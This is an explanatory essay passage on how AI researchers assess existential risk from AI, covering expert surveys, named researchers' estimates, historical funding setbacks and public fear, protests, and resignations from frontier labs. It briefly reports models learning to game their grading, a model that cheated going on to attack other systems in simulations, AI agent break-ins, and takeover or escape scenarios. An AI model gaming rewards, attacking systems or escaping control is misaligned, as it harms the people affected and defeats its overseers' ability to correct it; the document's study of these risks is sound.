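*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey that people now quote most. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each person answered only some of the questions, and the wording of the question on extinction varied at random.

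| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The mean in the first row (16%) is three times the median (5%) because a minority gave very high answers. Both are accurate summaries, and writers can cite either one. The spread is more informative than either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of these answers run from 0% to 70%.

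The first and last rows can't both be right. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause apparently raises the estimate by making the outcome easier to imagine.

About 68% of respondents thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Counting optimists and pessimists is therefore a poor way to measure how much danger researchers see.

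In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so slowing down would not mean falling behind competitors. Even so, only about 35% chose slower progress, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress.

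After reading a summary of the alignment problem, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems. About 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority, though this does not mean they wanted to do that research themselves. And 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research.

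The survey is now three years old, and some of its forecasts have proved wrong. Respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve a famous open problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. AI had done both by November 2026. Experts still disagreed widely in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of a forecasting panel that year put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. People who were so wrong about what AI could do may also be wrong about its danger, but these errors don't show whether 5% is too high or too low.

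### Surveys since 2023

AI researchers seem much less worried about extinction when nobody mentions it to them. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected what researchers think. On whether researchers are concerned about an existential threat, the team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes, "Our survey suggests not".

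This is consistent with the 2023 results, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about false information. Grace and colleagues found that 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, while a direct question makes them estimate a risk they might never have brought up. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the London team's respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. The team collected the answers in summer 2024, before the first reasoning models, so these results are also becoming outdated.

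Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This suggests a change from 2023, when 35% preferred slower progress. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because a researcher could want frontier labs to slow down and still hope for faster progress in, say, medical AI.

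Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey's question in its first wording, and the median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys of experts. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the danger may therefore wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

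### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers with papers at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. Respondents rated their agreement with common claims about AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

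| Claim | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

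Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a tool controlled by its users tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that it could be switched off, and that the risks were exaggerated. Those who saw future AI as an agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Much of the disagreement about p(doom) may therefore come from different ideas of what is being built.

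The clusters also differed over when to build AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry respondents were more divided, with 36% preferring rapid development. People who wanted AGI sooner were more likely to believe that it could always be turned off.

These groups are very small. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the claims. The gap between them and everyone else is still large enough to take seriously, but the small differences between academic and industry researchers could easily be due to chance.

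Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought they could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

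But knowledge explains only a little of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some of that correlation could arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field tested more directly whether information changes views by having respondents read a short passage, such as Russell's account of the alignment problem, Joy's essay or a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the passages clearly changed their views. The newcomers at the Harvard event described earlier did become more worried, but they heard an hour of argument and were not AI researchers.

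Workplace matters partly because people choose jobs that suit their beliefs. Someone who thinks AI can always be switched off is unlikely to spend a career on controlling it. Academics also have a professional reason to prefer solid results to predictions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an event held in October by the safety organisation FAR.AI, traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name because researchers had promised too much. By autumn 2026, however, university researchers found it hard to name a task that AI would not do soon. Some say that AI will surely overtake people at every cognitive task before long, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

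### What 10% means inside a lab

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Among lab researchers who have given figures in public, 10% is at the low end. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50% without giving a date, according to Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Researchers who publish such figures are probably more worried than colleagues who don't, so their estimates can't replace a survey of lab staff.

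To a member of the public, a 10% chance of human extinction from AI is a risk that strangers are imposing. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it amounts to 820 million expected deaths, and most people can do almost nothing about it. A lab researcher can hope to reduce the risk. Lowering the probability by one hundredth of a percentage point would save 820,000 lives in expectation, which makes the job look extremely worthwhile.

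But a researcher's work could also raise the risk. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 10% with them at the lab. They have a strong reason to stay if they believe it would be 10.01% without them, and an equally strong reason to leave if they believe it would be 9.99%. Nobody can measure differences that small, so researchers have to rely on judgement.

### The main positions

Individual researchers disagree widely about the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

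Paul Christiano has become more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* reports that in November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He attributes the risk to training that rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and to models learning to game the grading. In an Anthropic experiment, a model given tasks it could cheat on went on to attack other systems in simulations, which supports part of his argument but does not show that such a model could take over.

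Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has stressed that digital minds can share knowledge faster than people, who have to teach one another through language. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share all of it by combining their internal settings.

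Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to spread over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that an AI that followed instructions in a dangerously literal way would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with a major one. Epoch's finding that the best models still fall short of its standards for employees fits their view. Their view is hardest to defend for frontier labs, which use their own models as soon as they work, so AI could speed up AI research before hospitals or banks adopt it.

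LeCun doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI. He argues that a system trained mainly on text lacks the working model of the physical world that it would need to plan. He wants to build systems that learn such a model from video and other sensory data and have built-in limits on their behaviour. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on this approach. The mathematical results of 2026 show that language models can reason much further than many sceptics expected, but they do not answer his objection about the physical world. If his approach succeeds, someone will still have to show that the built-in limits work.

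Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the linguist Emily Bender object to the debate itself. In 2023, they and two co-authors responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of imaginary powerful minds draws attention away from exploited workers, copied data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Bender repeated the charge in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. The book treats predictions of doom and of paradise as two forms of the same hype, because both make the product sound immensely powerful, which helps the companies that sell it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticizes the 2023 survey on the grounds that questions about extinction promote the idea they are supposed to measure.

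The London team's results give this criticism some support, because most researchers did not name extinction when they could name any worry. The claim about distraction is weaker, at least for the public, since headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Commercial motives also can't explain every warning, since Hinton left Google to speak freely and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic.

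## How public fear reaches researchers through funding, customers and reputation

Researchers depend on funders, customers and universities, any of which could stop supporting a technology that frightens the public. If that happened often, public fear would slow AI development whether or not researchers shared it.

### IBM around 1960

In the 1950s IBM employed some of the first AI researchers. Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play checkers, Alex Bernstein wrote one that played chess, and Herbert Gelernter wrote one that proved geometry theorems. The company then lost interest in AI, and some histories attribute this partly to fear. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes Pamela McCorduck's account in *Machines Who Think*. IBM's sales executives worried that customers would find the machines so "psychologically threatening"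 that they would refuse to buy them. The company therefore ran a hard-sell campaign portraying the computer as a "quick moron" that could do only what people told it.

McCorduck also describes a complaint about wasted money, which can make shareholders want a project cancelled even if it frightens nobody. IBM had let Bernstein use its new 704 computer, hoping that good chess would convince businesspeople that computers could solve hard business problems. Stockholders then asked the company's president, Thomas Watson Jr., to explain "the money being wasted on playing games". Chess Programming Wiki's *IBM 704* reproduces the same passage. The article from Taiwan cites another history, by Daniel Crevier, as saying that Watson had had enough.

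There is little evidence that fear mattered. The executives were guessing how customers would feel, and McCorduck's account doesn't mention a customer who refused to buy. Their remedy was advertising, which could calm customers without ending any research. IBM had already lent machines and operators to *Desk Set*, a 1957 comedy about a computer arriving in an office. Ensmenger (2010), a historian of computing, calls it the first film of its era to deal seriously with what computers would do to organisations and professions.

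IBM did not abandon AI completely either. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, an internal IBM report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, but work on checkers and chess continued. The article from Taiwan claims that Samuel left to join IBM's competitors in Europe. But McCarthy and Feigenbaum, two fellow AI pioneers, write in their obituary *Arthur Samuel* (1990) that he stayed at IBM until he retired in 1966 and helped to establish the company's own European laboratories. They also tell a story that before the first checkers demonstration, Watson's father, who then ran IBM, predicted that it would raise the share price by 15 points, and the price rose by that much.

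IBM had public fears to worry about. Burck (1964) listed several in the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?*: mass unemployment, computers so intelligent that people would become humiliatingly inferior, and people leaving moral decisions to machines. Samuel, by then a consultant to IBM's director of research, thought that building a reasonable copy of the human brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He told the magazine that a machine could do nothing until somebody had shown it how, which was also the message of the sales campaign.

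Even if fear contributed to IBM's retreat, AI research grew quickly in those years because it had found another source of money. In 1962 the US Defense Department's research agency, later called DARPA, opened an office that funded AI on a much larger scale. The 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, had run on a grant of $7,500, while Project MAC, an MIT computing project the agency funded, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. J. C. R. Licklider, who first ran the office, wanted AI for military command systems and did not have to consider whether IBM's customers were nervous.

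### Broken promises

From the 1970s to the 2000s, a researcher who talked about building a machine as intelligent as a person risked not being taken seriously. The best-documented reason is that the field's founders had promised too much. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Burck found that he still stood by the forecast with three years left. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

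Many early programs failed because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Burck puts the number of possible choices in a game of checkers at 10⁴⁰. A computer examining a billion per second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to check them all. Samuel avoided this with rules of thumb, but many methods that worked on small puzzles failed on larger problems. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" a central criticism in a report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Wikipedia's *AI winter* attributes a large decrease in British AI research to the report.

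American researchers lost funding for similar reasons. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required military-funded research to have a military purpose, and some members of Congress asked why the government was paying for computers to play chess and checkers. DARPA also ended a large programme on understanding speech. Licklider, quoted by the National Research Council, said this was because the programme had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Researchers disagree about whether Lighthill's report had any effect in the United States.

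The same thing happened again in the 1980s. According to a newer version of Wikipedia's article, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, who had been through the cuts of the 1970s, warned businesses at a 1984 meeting that enthusiasm for AI was out of control and that disappointment would follow. A second long "AI winter" lasted from about 1987 to 1993. But researchers could hardly stop making promises. Those made in both early booms were rarely kept, but the field's funding depended on them, according to Technology's Stories, a site about the history of technology.

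In all these disputes, critics complained that AI could do too little. A funder who thinks a machine will never understand speech has little reason to fear that it will take over. The article from Taiwan attributes the stagnation of the 1970s partly to people who found AI frighteningly clever, but that fear does not appear in the funding decisions above.

The broken promises probably made it harder to warn about superintelligence, because anyone who did so had to assume that human-level AI was possible, the claim that had embarrassed the field. A cautious researcher therefore had a reason to avoid both building AGI and worrying about it in public.

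### Researchers' worry about a backlash

In 2008 the main American association of AI researchers, the AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its terms of reference gave "anxieties about AI in the public and scientific realms" as one reason. About two dozen leading researchers took part and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. They chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on some genetic experiments, to agree on how to continue safely.

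*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' interim report, describes overall scepticism among the AI researchers about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that examined these fears suggested telling people how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists were comfortable. It also saw value in research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. The 2009 *New York Times* article about the meeting nevertheless described the scientists as alarmed.

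Public fear led these researchers to hold a meeting and plan a campaign of reassurance, but it did not cost them money. Horvitz (2014) explains in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel also led to a much longer project. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that warnings in 2009 came from outside the field and seemed too alarmist. He writes that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear well.

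Andrew Ng, who had been on the panel, was not persuaded. In 2015, as chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such arguments, quotes a reply that a better comparison would be moving humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. The reply is a good one because companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI, whereas nobody was sending billions of people to Mars. Ng was arguing about which problems deserve attention now, so his comparison is little evidence of whether fear was hurting the field.

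The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argued that panic about AI could slow progress by discouraging public and private investment (ITIF, 2016). It made this argument when announcing that "alarmists" about AI had won its 2015 Luddite Award, for which the nominees also included campaigners against genetically modified food (ITIF, 2015). The alarmists received 27% of a public vote, according to The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. Corporate investment in AI instead grew to $252 billion in 2024, more than thirteen times the 2014 figure, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Musk, one of the people ITIF criticised, had helped to found OpenAI a month before the announcement.

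Some researchers shared the think tank's worry and acted on it in private. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) reports that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI led senior researchers to contact its authors, because they were concerned about its effect on funding for AI research. It also lists insults aimed at people who warn about AI, including "luddite", "paranoid" and "AI weenies". One anecdote cannot show how common such pressure was, and Yampolskiy has campaigned for the warnings to be taken seriously. But the anecdote suggests that researchers who expected a backlash tried to discourage the warnings, which could keep colleagues quiet even if no funder withdrew a grant.

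### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Other technologies show that public fear can do more damage than it has done to AI. People who had taken part in the debates about nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops spoke at one of the Royal Society's four workshops on AI narratives. Their accounts come from personal experience and do not measure how much research either field lost.

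Nuclear power suffered from both fear and broken promises. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting this decades later. According to the Royal Society, slow progress affected public and private investment, while images of mushroom clouds and fear of radiation influenced regulation. These effects are hard to separate. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than expected.

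Some workshop participants believed that fear had also made nuclear power safer, and it may have. The accident at Three Mile Island gave the industry a more specific reason to act, and within a year American nuclear operators had set up their own organisation to inspect one another's plants. Fear may therefore improve safety most when it follows a particular failure that engineers can study. A general fear of superintelligence gives them less to study, although the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did lead Anthropic to tighten its testing.

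In the debate about GM crops, people worried about food safety and genes spreading in the wild, but also about who would profit. The Royal Society describes the crops as a "lightning rod" for concerns about globalisation, corporate power and the legacy of colonialism. It sees a parallel with AI, which people also expect a few powerful companies or countries to control. Proof that a system is safe will not reassure people whose concern is who controls it.

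In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, because most consumers, farmers and politicians in many parts of Europe did not accept the technology. It stopped developing GM crops solely for the European market but continued its work for other markets. This is the clearest case in this section of public fear changing what a company's researchers did. It also illustrates replaceability, since other countries could continue the work that Europe rejected.

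AI is less exposed to this kind of opposition. GM crops need fields, official approval and people willing to eat them, whereas an AI company can sell to customers all over the world, including many who say they are afraid of its product. In the American polls described earlier, the use of AI rose along with concern about it, although IBM's salesmen had worried that frightened people would not buy computers. AI companies are more vulnerable where they need local permission, as they do for data centres.

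In Britain, AI may be acquiring a reputation like that of GM crops. Ipsos's national survey of attitudes to science now places AI alongside GM crops and animal experiments among the technologies that divide public opinion. It also found that concern has grown since 2019 about whether scientists properly consider the risks of new technologies.

### What Americans think of AI scientists

People may judge scientists differently from the technology they work on. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They surveyed nationally representative panels of roughly 1,500 to 1,700 adults between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated each group from 1 to 5 on 13 statements. In the table, higher scores mean more favourable views.

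| Statement concerns whether the scientists or their work | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit the respondent | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Respondents thought AI scientists were fairly competent but did not trust them much. They gave the lowest score for unintended consequences. AI's overall ratings did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as it became more familiar. The survey did not ask about superintelligence, and respondents who expected unintended consequences may have been thinking of lost jobs or false information.

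Political views made little difference to how people rated AI scientists. On the overall scale, liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. AI researchers may therefore be less likely than climate scientists to lose funding when a different party takes power, but they also lack a party that reliably defends them.

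Walter and colleagues also tested which opinions were associated with support for federal research funding. People's views of the scientists and their political ideology explained 61% of the variation in support for funding climate science and 46% for science in general, but only 20% for AI in 2025. For AI, the strongest predictor was whether people thought the research was beneficial. Other things being equal, support for funding was 0.31 standard deviations higher among respondents who rated the benefits one standard deviation higher. The figure for prudence, the factor that includes unintended consequences, was 0.12.

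These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if the public became more frightened. But they fit the history of AI funding, in which researchers lost money when their work looked useless, while it is less clear that they lost money when it looked dangerous. Federal funding matters much less to frontier labs than to universities, because private investors and customers pay for most of the labs' work. If frightened voters turned against federal funding, they might weaken university research, including research on safety, and leave the labs largely unaffected.

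### Protests, threats and attacks

A few people who fear advanced AI have protested outside the labs. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month, demanding that the company stop developing advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if its competitors did too. Both companies continued developing advanced AI.

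In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a man who had been involved with the protest group Stop AI. It also advised them to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction.

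Threats can make scientists abandon research. In 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up his experiments on monkeys after animal-rights activists harassed his family. No comparable case is known at a frontier AI lab. Researchers have resigned over the danger of AI, but those who publicly explained why cited their own fear of the technology, not pressure from protesters.

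There is also no good evidence that protests or attacks have made it harder for labs to hire. Labs can see whether fewer people apply, whether more candidates turn down offers and what reasons they give, but they don't publish this information. Any effect would be hard to distinguish from the effects of pay or competition between labs. Violence could even make employees more loyal to a company under attack, or make peaceful critics easier to dismiss. A hunger strike might have more influence on staff who already have doubts, since they walk past the protester every morning.

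### Growth despite the fear

The number of researchers has grown along with the money. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 1,838 papers in 2015, the year of Ng's remark and the Luddite Award. In 2025 it received 21,575, almost twelve times as many. Submissions are only a rough measure of the workforce, because one person can submit several papers and AI now makes papers quicker to write. Still, the field would be unlikely to grow like this if public fear were causing a severe shortage of researchers.

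Growth alone can't rule out a smaller effect. The conference's submissions grew by an average of about 28% a year. If they would have grown by 30% a year without public fear of AI, there would have been about 17% more papers in 2025, but nobody looking at the actual figures would notice the loss. To detect it, researchers would need to compare, for instance, similar universities in places where public fear rose at different times.

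Fear may also have changed who entered the field and what they chose to study, without reducing the total amount of research. Public alarm has made advanced AI sound powerful as well as dangerous, which could attract ambitious students and investors as easily as it repels others. Public fear could still slow the whole field by leading to legislation, which would bind companies whether or not their funders, customers or employees were afraid.

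## Researchers who stay out, refuse or leave

Few researchers who fear superintelligence have publicly declined to work on it. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, lists Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and nine other scientists who gave warnings when they left AI companies. Those who left gave various reasons, which often did not include superintelligence. Two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Signing it did not require them to give up their jobs.

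### Refusals before the frontier labs

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computer scientists should refuse some work even if they could do it well. He objected to putting computers in jobs that call for respect, understanding or love. He also opposed research on speech recognition, partly because it would let governments listen to telephone calls cheaply.

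Weizenbaum refused because he worried about what people would hand over to machines that could never share human concerns. His refusals did not depend on how intelligent machines could become, and he saw no limit to that in principle. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* "moralistic and incoherent". Other researchers carried on with speech recognition, and phones now transcribe speech routinely.

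A more recent refusal shows how quickly others can take over. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a popular program for detecting objects in images. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped computer vision research because of its military uses and threat to privacy. Two months later, other researchers published YOLOv4, which was faster and more accurate than his last version.

### Departures from 2023 to early 2026

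Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had thought general AI was decades away and no longer did, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Fear of superintelligence was one of his stated reasons, though he also worried about false information and lost jobs. He was 75 and said he was getting too old for technical work, so Google probably lost less research than his fame suggests. Hinton told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with a common excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

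The OpenAI resignations of 2024 are harder to classify. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, left in May after disputes over how much priority safety should get. But he said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI, and a month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence with Sutskever, resigned the same week. Leike cited the danger of machines smarter than people and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, so he evidently objected more to OpenAI's conduct than to working at a frontier lab.

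Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, left frontier labs altogether. He said he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly", especially in pursuing AGI, and put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity at 70%, according to the New York Post (2024). OpenAI had made departing employees' shares conditional on a promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign but kept his shares in the end.

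In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter from current and former lab employees. The NZ Herald reported that several people still at OpenAI endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation. Counts of public warnings therefore miss some worried researchers. Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August.

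News coverage treated two departures in February 2026 as part of the same trend, but neither was clearly about superintelligence. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, "not just" AI or biological weapons (quoted in Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*). Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. After leaving, he went to study poetry. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, warning that the technology could manipulate users in ways nobody yet understands. Kim (2026) criticized employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" and then disappear.

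### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's reason was much more specific. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest, but came to believe that no company could build self-improving AI responsibly, as Common Dreams reports from his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain who studied mathematics at Cambridge, had joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Most researchers who had left with public warnings worked on safety, but his job was to make models more capable.

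On 8 September he announced his resignation on X. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He said that AI was improving at an increasing pace and that people did not have it under control. OpenAI had just resolved the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours, and he feared what would happen when AI did AI research as well as it did mathematics. The break-in at Hugging Face in July made it seem plausible to him that an AI system could escape.

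In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) summarises Coxon's later interview with *New York Magazine*. When he started, the job had felt much like any other mathematical research. By the time he left, he thought he might be truly afraid of the next model he helped to train, or the one after that. Researchers still had to give AI ideas and direction, but he expected that a coming generation of models might need only to be told to do good research.

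A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year settled Coxon's decision to leave. According to Coxon, some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time. He had assumed that all of society would take AI seriously by the time superintelligence was close. Public fear did not drive him out of the field, and he might have stayed longer if it had already led to a government response.

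He gave up all his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, two months before employees begin to own their shares (Axios' *Scoop*). He still has equity in OpenAI, and his warning is unlikely to raise its value. He also left the industry and hopes to explain the future of AI to the public, as the AI Futures Project does. His fear is a credible reason for his decision because he stated it at the time, acted against his financial interest and did not take the same job elsewhere.

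Coxon has less evidence about the companies. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, objected that Coxon had revealed no "specific company wrongdoing" (Fortune (2026)). That objection matters if the post was meant as whistleblowing, but Coxon was complaining about a race that was already public.

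He wanted the leading companies to agree at least not to speed up recursive self-improvement. He also thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might prove necessary, according to Hajdari in *'A gamble with our lives'*. When Booth asked whether he regretted his contribution, he answered "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

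Evan Hubinger replied, "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance of human extinction at over 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but stressed that current models pose relatively little risk and that his worry was recursive self-improvement arriving sooner than expected (Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*). Many reports of his reply left this out. Newton (2026) notes in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years, so Coxon's resignation did not change his mind about the danger.

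Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, explained in a personal reply to Coxon why people continue despite such beliefs. He cited commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise win the race. He thought more senior people were generally more concerned. He wrote that developers could nudge models towards better behaviour but could not reliably align them, and that the plan, as far as there was one, was to make AI good enough at alignment research to align its successors better than people can align today's models. Marks had signed the July letter, and he stayed at Anthropic because he hoped his safety research would make extinction less likely.

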